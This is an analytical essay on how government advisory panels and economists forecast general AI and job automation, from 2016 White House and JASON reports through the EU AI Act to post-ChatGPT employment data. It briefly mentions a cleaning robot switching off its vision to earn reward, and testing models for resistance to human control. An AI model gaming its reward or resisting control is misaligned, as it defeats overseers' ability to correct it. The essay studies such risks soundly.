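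The White House also recommended that the subcommittee update the list of milestones and report on them regularly to senior officials, and that companies tell the government when they were likely to reach one. But the administration left office three months after publishing these recommendations. It had also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made laboratories more secretive, and OpenAI did withhold the size and training details of GPT-4 in 2023.

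The National Science and Technology Council concluded that long-term worries about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the worries were justified: deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on the longer-term ones. This is a better argument than simply dismissing the worries, because agencies that learn to check today's systems will be better prepared for stronger ones.

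The claim that the smaller and larger dangers call for almost identical policies fails for measures that only the larger danger would justify. Testing an unreleased model to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon, or would resist human control, is expensive, and an agency that worries only about biased sentencing software has no reason to require it. The two sets of policies looked almost identical in 2016 partly because no system existed that anyone could usefully test this way.

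The White House had nevertheless met people who took those dangers seriously. One speaker at its workshop on safety and control was Dario Amodei, first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", who later led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-founded Anthropic. The officials quoted the paper's list of problems at length. In one, a cleaning robot switches off its own vision because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The officials classed these problems as engineering, alongside the safety of aircraft and power plants, and treated loss of control over a superintelligence as a separate and speculative matter.

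### JASON's advice to the Pentagon

The Defense Department told JASON that the military needed versatile machines for unpredictable surroundings, and asked whether the breakthroughs needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had occurred. "Generally speaking, no," JASON replied, because progress was still coming one domain at a time. Despite the revolution in AI, it saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and it advised the department to keep its AGI research "modest".

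JASON was blunter than the White House about the risk of catastrophe. After mentioning warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk, it wrote that to most computer scientists such threats "seem at best uninformed". The Stanford study it relied on had made a narrower claim, finding "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", which did not rule out a later threat.

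JASON's report was the most technical of these, so readers can see where its reasoning went wrong. JASON explained that networks became more accurate as the network and its training data grew together, and that the available computing power limited this growth. Developers kept most networks small enough to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics chips, and doubling both the network and the data would quadruple the training time. JASON also observed that much of the leading research was possible only at large organisations. Anyone who extended those trends would have predicted enormous networks built by a few rich companies, which is what happened.

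JASON did not expect such a network to be general. It believed that performance depended on large sets of labelled examples, such as thousands of photographs that people had marked "cat" or "dog". If every task needs its own labelled set, progress in one domain does little for the next. JASON knew of several ways to learn without labels but thought they worked only "in special cases". A language model avoids most of this labelling because it learns by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which already contains the right answer. One round of training on a large part of the internet can therefore prepare a model for many tasks for which nobody labelled examples.

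The JASON scientists discussed a photograph of a street accordionist and a passer-by, and noted that no machine could yet discuss whether the passer-by was about to leave a tip. But they saw "no clear, bright line" between such questions and what computer vision could already do, and thought that deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) might be able to answer them with a broad enough set of data. Six years later, GPT-4 could answer questions about pictures. JASON did not include this idea in its findings, which describe deep learning mainly as a component of hybrid systems that would also use other methods.

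JASON was too optimistic about self-driving cars. It wrote that policy limited them more than technology did, but in 2025 Waymo was still carrying passengers in only five US cities. The same document also supports a more cautious view, because JASON told the army to expect at least a decade of difficult work on driverless ground vehicles.

### Two reports from 2018

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence, citing one piece of written evidence, from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The committee therefore used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless it specified otherwise. It had discussed superintelligent machines, but judged the real risks and opportunities to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

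The committee's report opens with an imagined day in the life of an office worker. Software summarises a stack of legal documents for a meeting, a fraudulent email imitates the style of the worker's partner almost perfectly, and a bank's helpful telephone agent, Sarah, turns out to be a program. The committee presented all of this as technology already in use or about to arrive, and the scenario has held up well as a description of life with language models. But according to the footnotes, each event involved a different kind of product, from legal software to customer-service chatbots. Like the Japanese panels a year later, the committee recognised the uses but did not foresee that a single system would serve them all.

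The committee also warned that the focus on deep learning might be distracting attention from other research that "could contribute to the next big advances in the field". It had heard that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, once dismissed neural networks as "sterile", and it drew the fair lesson that unfashionable ideas sometimes succeed. But the next big advance came from more deep learning, so the warning was misleading as a forecast. It was still reasonable advice about public money, since companies were already paying for deep learning and the state could support research they neglected.

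The committee also asked the government to convene a global summit on norms for developing and regulating AI. Britain hosted such a meeting five years later, after ChatGPT's release. The committee deserves some credit for expecting AI to become a matter for diplomacy, but it wanted a summit on AI in general and had already set aside the most extreme risks.

GAO was the most cautious about general AI, reporting only that "some observers" thought it unlikely for decades. Its examples of narrow AI included tax-preparation software and online chatbots that "answer questions specific to a product or service". Its examples of general AI were fictional: HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Data, the android in *Star Trek*. A reader in 2018 could not have told from these examples how to classify a chatbot that could answer questions about almost anything.

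GAO's classification did allow for something in between. Following Launchbury, it divided AI into three waves. First-wave systems follow rules that experts write. Second-wave systems learn from data but have no grasp of context and very little ability to reason. A third wave, then just beginning, would add context, abstraction and the ability to explain decisions. GAO's example of a third-wave system was a ship that could sail for months without human help.

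Language models do not fit the sequence. They are statistical systems that learn from data, as in the second wave, yet they follow context over many pages and can reason through mathematics problems. The prediction that systems would handle context better was correct, but the scheme tied that improvement to explainability, and language models are still poor at reliably explaining why they produced an answer.

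Before the forum met, GAO chose four sectors for close study: cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. All four mattered, and GAO's statement that fully self-driving vehicles might be available within a decade was sound. But GAO did not choose education, office work or software development, where language models spread early.

| Report | Wording on general AI | Examples of language technology |
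|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Not "for at least decades" | Translation, as a form of narrow AI |
| JASON, 2017 | "No present signs" of a revolution | Speech recognition and translation, as separate trained tasks |
| GAO, March 2018 | "Unlikely to be achieved for decades", according to some observers | Chatbots for a single product or service |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, April 2018 | "Little to no progress" | Document summaries, chatbots, imitation of a person's style |

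### The missing category

These reports used "narrow" and "general" to describe more than the number of tasks a system can do. A general system had to perform many tasks and perform them as well as a person. JASON added the condition that it could sustain "long-term goals and intent". A system can have some of these qualities without the others. A chess program has one ability at a superhuman level, while GPT-3 had many abilities, most of them well below the level of a competent adult, and no goals of its own that it pursued from one day to the next.

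The panels' definitions therefore had the same gap between narrow and general AI as the chart in *Global Trends 2040*. The National Science and Technology Council had given a reason to expect that no system would occupy that gap for long. Each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, which made it "infeasible" to extend one solution to broad intelligence. This was a fair observation about the technology of 2016, but once officials had built it into their definitions, it was easy to forget that research could overturn it.

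The division between general and narrow AI also affected who took responsibility. An official who asked in 2019 whether the government needed a policy on general AI would have learned that the technology was decades away, and that existing authorities could handle narrow AI. The White House wanted to begin with current rules for products such as cars and aircraft, and the Lords thought that existing regulators were "best placed" to oversee AI in their own sectors. That works for software that reads X-rays, but a model used by patients, pupils, programmers and fraudsters doesn't belong to any one sector. Neither answer would have prompted the official to prepare for such a model.

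Some bodies distinguished narrow from general AI simply to keep their work manageable. In September 2019, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, slides for a study at MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), a defence research centre, said the study would address "Narrow AI not General AI". The laboratory defined narrow AI by functions such as learning and reasoning, which was broad enough to include a language model. But each of its examples, which included robot vacuum cleaners, spam filters and driverless vehicles, performed a single task.

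### Were the panels just repeating the experts?

The usual defence of the panels is that they reported what researchers believed, and that a committee of peers or federal officials should not overrule the scientists it consults. Those scientists had reason to be careful. The White House cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years; it took forty. It also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years after the forecast was made. A government that believed each of these predictions would have repeatedly prepared for the wrong thing.

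The White House forecast may also turn out to be right, because its 20 years don't end until 2036 and its definition of general AI is demanding. The models of 2025 struggled with analogue clocks and did not match a person across all cognitive tasks. Given how fast agents improved between then and April 2026, "very unlikely" now looks much too confident, but it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

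This supports the panels' timing better than their categories. Researchers had told the White House how a system might become broad step by step, and JASON had seen no sharp line between current abilities and general ones. The panels' conclusions made too little use of this material because they organised their advice around when machines would equal people, and "not soon" was a sensible answer to that question. No panel gave prominence to what governments should do about a machine that was fairly good at nearly everything.

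The word "consensus" also overstated how much the experts agreed, since their estimates for general AI ranged from 2030 to several centuries away. The White House could have written just as accurately that a minority of serious researchers expected general AI within 15 years, which might have led a cautious minister to ask for a plan.

### A commission that knew the companies

By 2021 the US government had an AI advisory panel with unusually close ties to the companies whose work it was assessing, so distance from the laboratories could no longer excuse a poor forecast. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with 15 members and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as chair. The other members included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google, and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft had invested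 in OpenAI in 2019 and taken an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology in September 2020.

In its final report of more than 700 pages, published in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. It wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. The commission did better than any earlier panel at recognising AI's importance and prompting action, and Congress wrote several of its recommendations into defence legislation.

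None of the 16 chapters in the commission's report was devoted to general-purpose models. The commission organized its advice around weapons, intelligence, talent, microchips, intellectual property and rivalry with China. These subjects came from its national security mandate, and language models later made several of them more important. Although its members had access to the companies and knew the technology at first hand, the commission still asked mainly how AI would affect competition between countries.

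The commission urged the United States to affirm publicly that only human beings could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of that decision. The commission's proposal addressed a catastrophic risk from AI before ChatGPT, but its concern was that governments would give machines too much authority, rather than that people might fail to control a general model. Britain's national AI strategy, published six months after the commission's report, did refer to the long-term risk from AGI.

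The British Parliament's tone changed after ChatGPT. In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* opened with the words "The world is facing an inflection point". The 2018 committee had called the real risks mundane, but the 2024 report recorded both the fear that machines might one day escape human understanding and control and the view that the whole subject was over-hyped. It also looked less far ahead, asking how language models in particular were likely to develop over the next three years, a period its members could check.

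### The European Union's AI Act as a forecast

A law implies a forecast, because its drafters have to guess what it will need to regulate. In April 2021, ten months after OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3, the European Commission proposed the AI Act. It sorted AI systems by "intended purpose", the use the provider had in mind. The proposal would ban a few purposes, such as the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and classify others as high-risk, including recruitment, exam marking and credit decisions. Providers of high-risk systems would have to control the quality of their training data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Most other systems would face few duties or none.

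This approach follows the European tradition of product safety, in which the rules for a toy differ from those for a lift because people use them differently. An advantage is that the rules can also differ for the same face-matching program, which can be harmless in a photo album and dangerous at a border. But the approach requires each system to have a purpose its maker can state in advance.

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models themselves, which have no single intended purpose. If a small firm had built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 under the proposal, it would have been responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen and could not change. OpenAI, which had the data, could have replied that it had not built a recruitment system.

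The Commission had partly addressed generated text and images. Its definition of AI included systems that produce "content", and its rules would have required that people be told when they were talking to a machine and that anyone publishing a deepfake label it. These rules would have covered ChatGPT as a chatbot but would not have required OpenAI to test the model behind it.

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Slovenia was chairing the talks between member states on the EU's proposed AI Act and circulated a revised text with an article on "general purpose AI systems". It described these as systems that could perform widely applicable functions such as recognising speech, generating video, answering questions and translating. The article usefully named a category that had been missing, but its remedy was weak. Such systems would not fall under the law merely because they were on the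 market, and whoever gave one a regulated purpose would take on the duties.

| Date | Step | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft | Names the category, and places duties on whoever gives the system a regulated purpose |
| May 2022 | French draft | Places some high-risk duties on the original makers |
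| December 2022 | Member states' common position | Keeps duties for makers, with details to follow in a later measure |
| June 2023 | European Parliament's position | Adds separate duties for "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Sets duties for all general-purpose models, and stricter ones for the most powerful |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | Duties for these models apply from August 2025 |

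The French draft of May 2022 mattered more because it moved some of the responsibility to the companies that trained the systems. Member states' ambassadors settled their common position on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it in December. Europe's governments had therefore identified the development and begun to act on it before ChatGPT. They had not foreseen how urgent it would become, since they left the Commission to work out later how the duties would apply.

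ChatGPT made general-purpose AI, which had entered the EU's draft AI Act as a clarification, one of the last and hardest points in the negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the underlying models, partly to protect European developers. France had moved some way from its own draft of the previous year.

The final Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whether or not it matches human ability. The panels of 2016 to 2018 had no category for such models. Every provider has to document its model, with some exemptions for open-source releases, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These risks include help with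 making weapons and problems in keeping a model under human control, according to the preamble.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of adjustable values in a model by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. GPT-3 had 175 billion values and trained on about 300 billion fragments, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The threshold is a new forecast that danger will keep pace with the computing power used in training. Companies have since found ways to get more ability from less training, and the Act allows the Commission to change the threshold.

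## Official estimates of jobs at risk from automation

While advisory panels were concluding that general AI was decades away, economists were asking which jobs ordinary software and robots could take over. They answered in percentages, which are easy to misread. An estimate of automation risk gives the likelihood that machines could take over a job's tasks. An estimate of exposure measures how far those tasks overlap with what AI can do, whether AI would replace the worker or help them. A translator who gets first drafts from a language model is highly exposed, but might end up with either less work or more. Neither estimate counts lost jobs, though newspapers often treated automation risk as if it did.

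### How 70 judgements became 47%

Many governments started from an estimate in *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne, that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of "computerisation". Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a database of each occupation's skills and tasks built for the US Department of Labor, and kept 702 occupations covering about 138 million jobs. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled only the 70 occupations they felt most confident about, based on the descriptions. They marked an occupation 1 if the best computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not.

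They then chose nine O*NET ratings to represent three abilities that they thought machines would lack for some time. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence. A statistical model looked for a pattern connecting the nine ratings with the 70 labels, and Frey and Osborne used that pattern to score all 702 occupations. The model gives each occupation a hidden "automatability" value, f, and converts it into a probability:

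P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 50%, an f of 2 gives about 88%, and an f of −3 gives about 5%. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70%, then counted everyone who worked in the high-risk occupations.

"The Future of Employment" tested its model by training it on half of the occupations that a group of researchers had labelled as automatable or not, then checking its answers against the other half. This was repeated a hundred times. The model scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This is good evidence that the group labelled consistently, but it can't show that they were right about what machines could do, because the model was only reproducing their opinions.

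The model sometimes contradicted the group's labels. The group had labelled waiters and waitresses as impossible to automate, but the model gave them a 94% probability of automation. It gave surveyors, whom the group had labelled automatable, 38%. Frey and Osborne expected some disagreement because they regarded the labels as imperfect measurements that the model could correct. But they had chosen those 70 occupations because they were sure of the labels, so it is odd to prefer the model's estimate for waiters.

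Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and gave the time frame only as "perhaps a decade or two". But readers had some reason to take the 47% for a forecast, because in the same paper Frey and Osborne described the probabilities as "a rough timeline" and expected computers to replace workers in the high-risk occupations relatively soon.

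### Scoring jobs instead of occupations

Three years later, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), written by economists for the OECD, estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. The paper starts from Frey and Osborne's scores but applies them to individual jobs, because two people with the same job title can do quite different work. Its estimate differs from theirs because of this method, not because it found machines less capable.

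The paper's two examples show how much this matters. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks work without group work or face-to-face contact. They gave retail salespeople a 92% probability, but only 4% of salespeople work that way. If working with other people were enough to take a job out of the high-risk group, 76% of the clerks' jobs and 96% of the salespeople's jobs would leave it.

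| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's score | High-risk jobs, scoring the occupation | High-risk jobs, scoring each job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bookkeeping clerks | 98% | 100 | 24 |
| 100 retail salespeople | 92% | 100 | 4 |
| 100 registered nurses | 0.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole town | – | 200 (67%) | 28 (9%) |

"The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" estimated how Frey and Osborne's automation scores varied with what American workers reported in PIAAC, the OECD's adult skills survey, about their tasks, education, pay and employer. It then used the result to score each worker in 21 countries. On average, an estimated 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation, with a range from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

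The 70% threshold exaggerates the difference between the two approaches. If an occupation has ten workers and a score of 75%, all ten count as high-risk. If scoring each worker separately gives six of them 65% and four of them 90%, the average is still 75%, but only four count as high-risk. Separate scoring can also raise the count, since an occupation at 65% may include a few workers at 80%. It lowered the American total because Frey and Osborne's scores were bunched near 0 and 100%, and separate scoring moved both groups towards the middle.

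Part of that movement probably comes from the statistical method rather than from workers' tasks. When a model predicts scores from incomplete information, its predictions usually vary less than the scores themselves, so some workers would have fallen below 70% even if everyone in an occupation did identical work.

A good reply on Frey and Osborne's behalf is that employers can redesign work to suit machines, which a survey of how people work now will miss. A task that people do face to face today need not stay that way. An online shop, for example, sells goods without any conversation between a salesperson and the customer. Frey and Osborne gave a similar example from warehouses, where robots struggled to find their way until a company called Kiva Systems stuck bar codes on the floor.

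The OECD's next estimate, in Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), put 14% of jobs at risk from automation across 32 countries. It used finer occupational categories than the previous one and kept closer to Frey and Osborne's original bottlenecks to automation. IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) equates the 14% to more than 66 million workers. The figure for the United States was 10%.

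The estimates of 47%, 9% and 14% all rely on the same 70 labels, which a group in Oxford had chosen by 2013. The gaps between the estimates could have misled a minister into thinking that experts disagreed widely about technology. If the group misjudged what would be difficult for machines, refining the later calculations could not correct the error.

### How governments used the figures

In 2016, White House economists told Congress that they put the risk of automation at 83% for work paying less than $20 an hour, 31% for work paying $20 to $40 and 4% for work paying more. HuffPost's *White House Predicts Robots May Take Over Many Jobs* presented the 83% as the chance that a low-paid worker would lose their job to a robot. The White House's December report presented it as the share of low-paid jobs that would come under pressure from automation. These claims are very different, because pressure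 might mean lower pay or different duties, and a worker may leave a job years before it disappears.

The December report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, also drew on Frey and Osborne (Oxford Martin School, 2016). The White House named driving and housecleaning as jobs that AI might affect in the near term. It described AI as "not a single technology, but rather a collection of technologies" for specific tasks, and therefore expected its effects to be uneven. The December report thus applied the October report's view of AI as narrow to the labour market.

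Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published the lowest of the official figures in March 2019. The ONS analysed the jobs of 20 million people and found 7.4% at high risk of automation, according to the BBC's *Automation could replace 1.5 million jobs, says ONS*. The figure is for England, as Lewis Silkin's *Which occupations are at highest risk of being automated?* (2019) notes, though some headlines applied it to all of Britain. The share had fallen since 2011, and the ONS suggested that some of the automation might already have happened.

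ONS (2019) ranked waiters and waitresses, shelf fillers and basic sales jobs as the most at risk of automation, and doctors, university teachers and senior staff in education as the least. Athow (2020), writing to a member of Parliament on behalf of the ONS, put the probabilities at 72.1% for waiters, 71.7% for shelf fillers, 20.3% for university teachers and 18.1% for doctors. Frey and Osborne's group had thought waiters' jobs impossible to automate, but the ONS ranked them as the most automatable in England. The waiters' score is barely above the 70% that these studies usually take as the start of high risk, so a slightly stricter threshold could have removed a large group of workers from the high-risk total.

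| Estimate | Published | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | 47% | US jobs, scored by occupation |
| White House economists | 2016 | 83%, 31% and 4% | US jobs in three pay bands |
| *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* | 2016 | 9% | Individual jobs in 21 countries |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | 2018 | 14% | Individual jobs in 32 countries |
| ONS | 2019 | 7.4% | Jobs in England |

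None of these estimates has a definite date, so none can be proved wrong outright. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes forecasts that can be checked against events, because it projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, it projected that between 2021 and 2031 employment would grow by 20% for interpreters and translators and by 25% for software developers and testers, and would shrink by 4% for customer service representatives. A year later, it projected growth of only 4% for interpreters and translators between 2022 and 2032.

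The Bureau projects how many jobs there will be, which is what most people care about. The weakness of its projections is that they extend past patterns. Frey and Osborne had noted that the Bureau allows for normal technical progress but leaves out breakthroughs that may seem conjectural. That rule is sensible in most decades, but it meant the September 2022 projections could hardly have anticipated ChatGPT. The final results for all three occupations won't be known until 2031.

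### Safe writers and endangered roofers

Nearly all the estimates assumed that machines would take routine and manual work first, while creative and social work stayed safe. Good evidence supported this. From the 1970s, computers had replaced filing clerks and switchboard operators, whose work follows explicit rules, and had made many graduates more productive. Frey and Osborne argued that machines that learned from data could also do work without explicit rules, such as driving a car, but they still treated work requiring creativity or social intelligence as beyond what machines could do.

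"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) predicted two waves of automation. In the first, machines would replace most workers in transport and logistics, most office support staff and most factory workers. Progress would then slow, and the second wave, which would reach work that needs creative and social intelligence, would begin only after engineers had solved much harder problems. The estimated risk of automation tended to be lower in occupations with higher pay and more educated workers.

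| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Software developers (applications) | 4.2% |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% |
| Technical writers | 89% |
| Taxi drivers | 89% |
| Roofers | 90% |
| Paralegals | 94% |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% |
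| Telemarketers | 99% |

Some of these estimates look accurate today, such as those for technical writers, paralegals and telemarketers, whose work suits language models well. But it is hard to defend ranking roofers, cooks and taxi drivers as far more at risk than software developers, because by 2025 AI was far better at repairing software than robots were at housework.

Frey and Osborne's reasoning about creativity explains what went wrong. They thought a machine could easily produce something new, but that it was hard to state what people value clearly enough for a programmer to encode it. For instance, nobody can write down the rules that make a joke funny. Language models didn't need written rules because they learned from enormous numbers of examples, including jokes, and companies then adjusted them using people's ratings of their answers.

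In their 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that with enough data, machines could do almost any task outside certain engineering bottlenecks. They described how Google improved its translations by learning from United Nations documents that people had translated, but didn't consider that the world's stories, advice and arguments might be used as data in the same way. They also thought that social interaction was hard for computers even when "reduced to pure text", and cited the failure of chat programs to pass as human in an annual competition. That was true at the time but was a poor guide to the next decade or two.

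"The Future of Employment" (2013) said that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable", and that large collections of code might eventually let algorithms learn to write programs from a person's specification. This accurately describes what AI coding tools now do. Yet the table at the back of the paper, whose totals governments quoted, gives software developers a 4.2% chance of automation. That figure came from a formula that treated a job's need for originality as protection against automation, and didn't reflect the paper's own discussion of the technology.

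### The evidence that pointed to offices

Measuring AI's progress directly, rather than asking which jobs seemed routine, was likely to produce a different ranking. Michael Webb, an economist then at Stanford, did this in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020) by comparing the wording of patents with that of job descriptions to find tasks that inventors were trying to automate. AI patents overlapped most with highly skilled, well-paid jobs, while robot patents overlapped most with low-paid manual jobs.

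Songül Tolan and colleagues, in work linked to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimated jobs' exposure to AI using the tests on which AI researchers compete. *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (2021) connects 59 kinds of work task to 14 mental abilities, such as attention or language comprehension, and those abilities to 328 AI tests. Jobs counted as more exposed if they relied on abilities whose tests researchers were working on intensively. Some occupations that earlier automation had not affected, including doctors, were rated as highly exposed. Linking tasks to tests through abilities let the researchers identify exposure in jobs for which nobody had yet built an AI product.

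The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (December 2021) combined measurements of AI's progress between 2010 and 2015 with information about the abilities each occupation needs. AI had improved most at skills such as memorisation, ordering information and deductive reasoning, and least at physical skills. The most exposed workers were therefore business professionals, managers, scientists and engineers, and people in legal, social and cultural professions. Cleaners, farm labourers and food preparation assistants were the least exposed.

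Eleven months earlier, in January 2021, the OECD had published almost the opposite ranking. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) ranked food preparation assistants highest, with 50.1% of their jobs at high risk, and chief executives and senior officials lowest, with 1.1%. The two rankings don't strictly contradict each other, because they measure different things. The January ranking covers all kinds of automation, including robots, and was meant to identify jobs that machines could take over. The December ranking covers only AI and includes jobs that AI might merely assist.

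The December ranking correctly identified the part of the workforce most exposed to AI a year before ChatGPT, using data from before the transformer existed. The OECD was much less sure how exposure would affect workers. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew faster in the more exposed occupations, at least where workers used computers a lot. A difference in exposure as large as that between American clerks and production managers was associated with 5.7 percentage points more employment growth. The OECD warned that this did not establish cause and effect, and advised governments to teach digital skills.

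Britain's official view changed after ChatGPT. In November 2023 the Department for Education published *The impact of AI on UK jobs and training*, which ranked occupations by exposure to AI. Management consultants, accountants and psychologists were near the top, and teachers were highly exposed to language models in particular. Roofers, plasterers and professional sports players were near the bottom. In 2019 the ONS had put university teachers among the three occupations in England least at risk of automation. The department measured exposure and the ONS measured automation risk, so both could be right about teachers. But a school that used the 2019 list to decide which staff most needed to learn about AI would have put canteen workers ahead of teachers.

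### Employment before and after ChatGPT

The OECD's January 2021 paper is a rare case of an official body checking its own estimate. The OECD took the 14% figure, which described jobs in 2012, and looked at what had happened by 2019. Employment had grown in every country it examined, and growth was no weaker in countries with more jobs at risk. Within countries, though, employment did grow more slowly in the occupations ranked as riskier. It rose by 6% in the riskier half and by 18% in the safer half.

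The routine-work assumption was therefore a fairly good, though far from perfect, guide to the years before language models. Food preparation assistants, the occupation at greatest risk, had the second-fastest growth of the 38 occupations compared, behind computing professionals. The biggest fall, of 13.5%, was among miscellaneous clerical workers. A high risk score was evidently a better indicator of the average prospects of many occupations together than of the prospects of any one of them.

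The most detailed evidence for the period since November 2022 comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026, dividing occupations into five groups by exposure to language models. They found no sign of widespread job losses. After ChatGPT's release, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

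Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

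Employers seem to have opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before, and base pay hardly changed. The drop in hiring does not show up in counts of dismissals, which exclude people who never get a first job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated exposure from replacement, using data published by the AI company Anthropic on whether people use its model, Claude, to do a task for them or to help them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task, but did not show the same pattern where it mostly helped. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where more of the use was for help. These results are the strongest reason not to treat a ranking of jobs by exposure as a list of jobs that will disappear.

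Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to measure a causal effect. More and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms.

Education is the most serious complication. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees halved the difference to about 9 points. Graduates may have been having a bad few years for reasons other than AI. But AI is particularly good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. The gap also kept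 widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when technology firms and computing jobs were excluded. AI seems more likely than not to be responsible for some of the gap, though nobody can yet say how much.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in Britain and the United States. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, without a visible fall in total employment. Head Topics, a news site, reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations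 with little exposure to AI, which suggests that other factors were reducing their hiring.

### Who, how many and how fast

The estimates from before 2020 were poor predictors of which workers language models would affect. They correctly rated many clerical workers and telephone sales staff as high risk, but they also rated cooks and roofers as high risk and software developers and writers as low risk. The exposure studies of 2020 and 2021 also predated ChatGPT, but they were much more accurate because they started from what AI was improving at.

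The ONS put almost 16% of workers aged 20 to 24 at high risk of automation, compared with 1.3% of those aged 35 to 39 (Goodman, 2019, *Women, Young People's Jobs Face Greatest Automation Risk in U.K*). Young workers are the group whose employment has suffered in American occupations exposed to AI. But the ONS considered the young to be at risk largely because so many of them wait at tables and fill shelves, whereas the American losses are in occupations such as software development and customer service. A sixteen-year-old who followed the official lists in 2018 might well have chosen computing over catering, and would have graduated into a field where employers were cutting back on beginners.

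Nothing close to 47% of jobs, or even 7.4%, has disappeared because of AI. The American figures give a rough upper limit for the losses among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall of 21 workers per 100 in those groups, the loss would be at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Frey and Osborne and the OECD never predicted losses, so their estimates are compatible with almost any number of lost jobs and are of little use to a finance ministry that has to plan for unemployment benefits.

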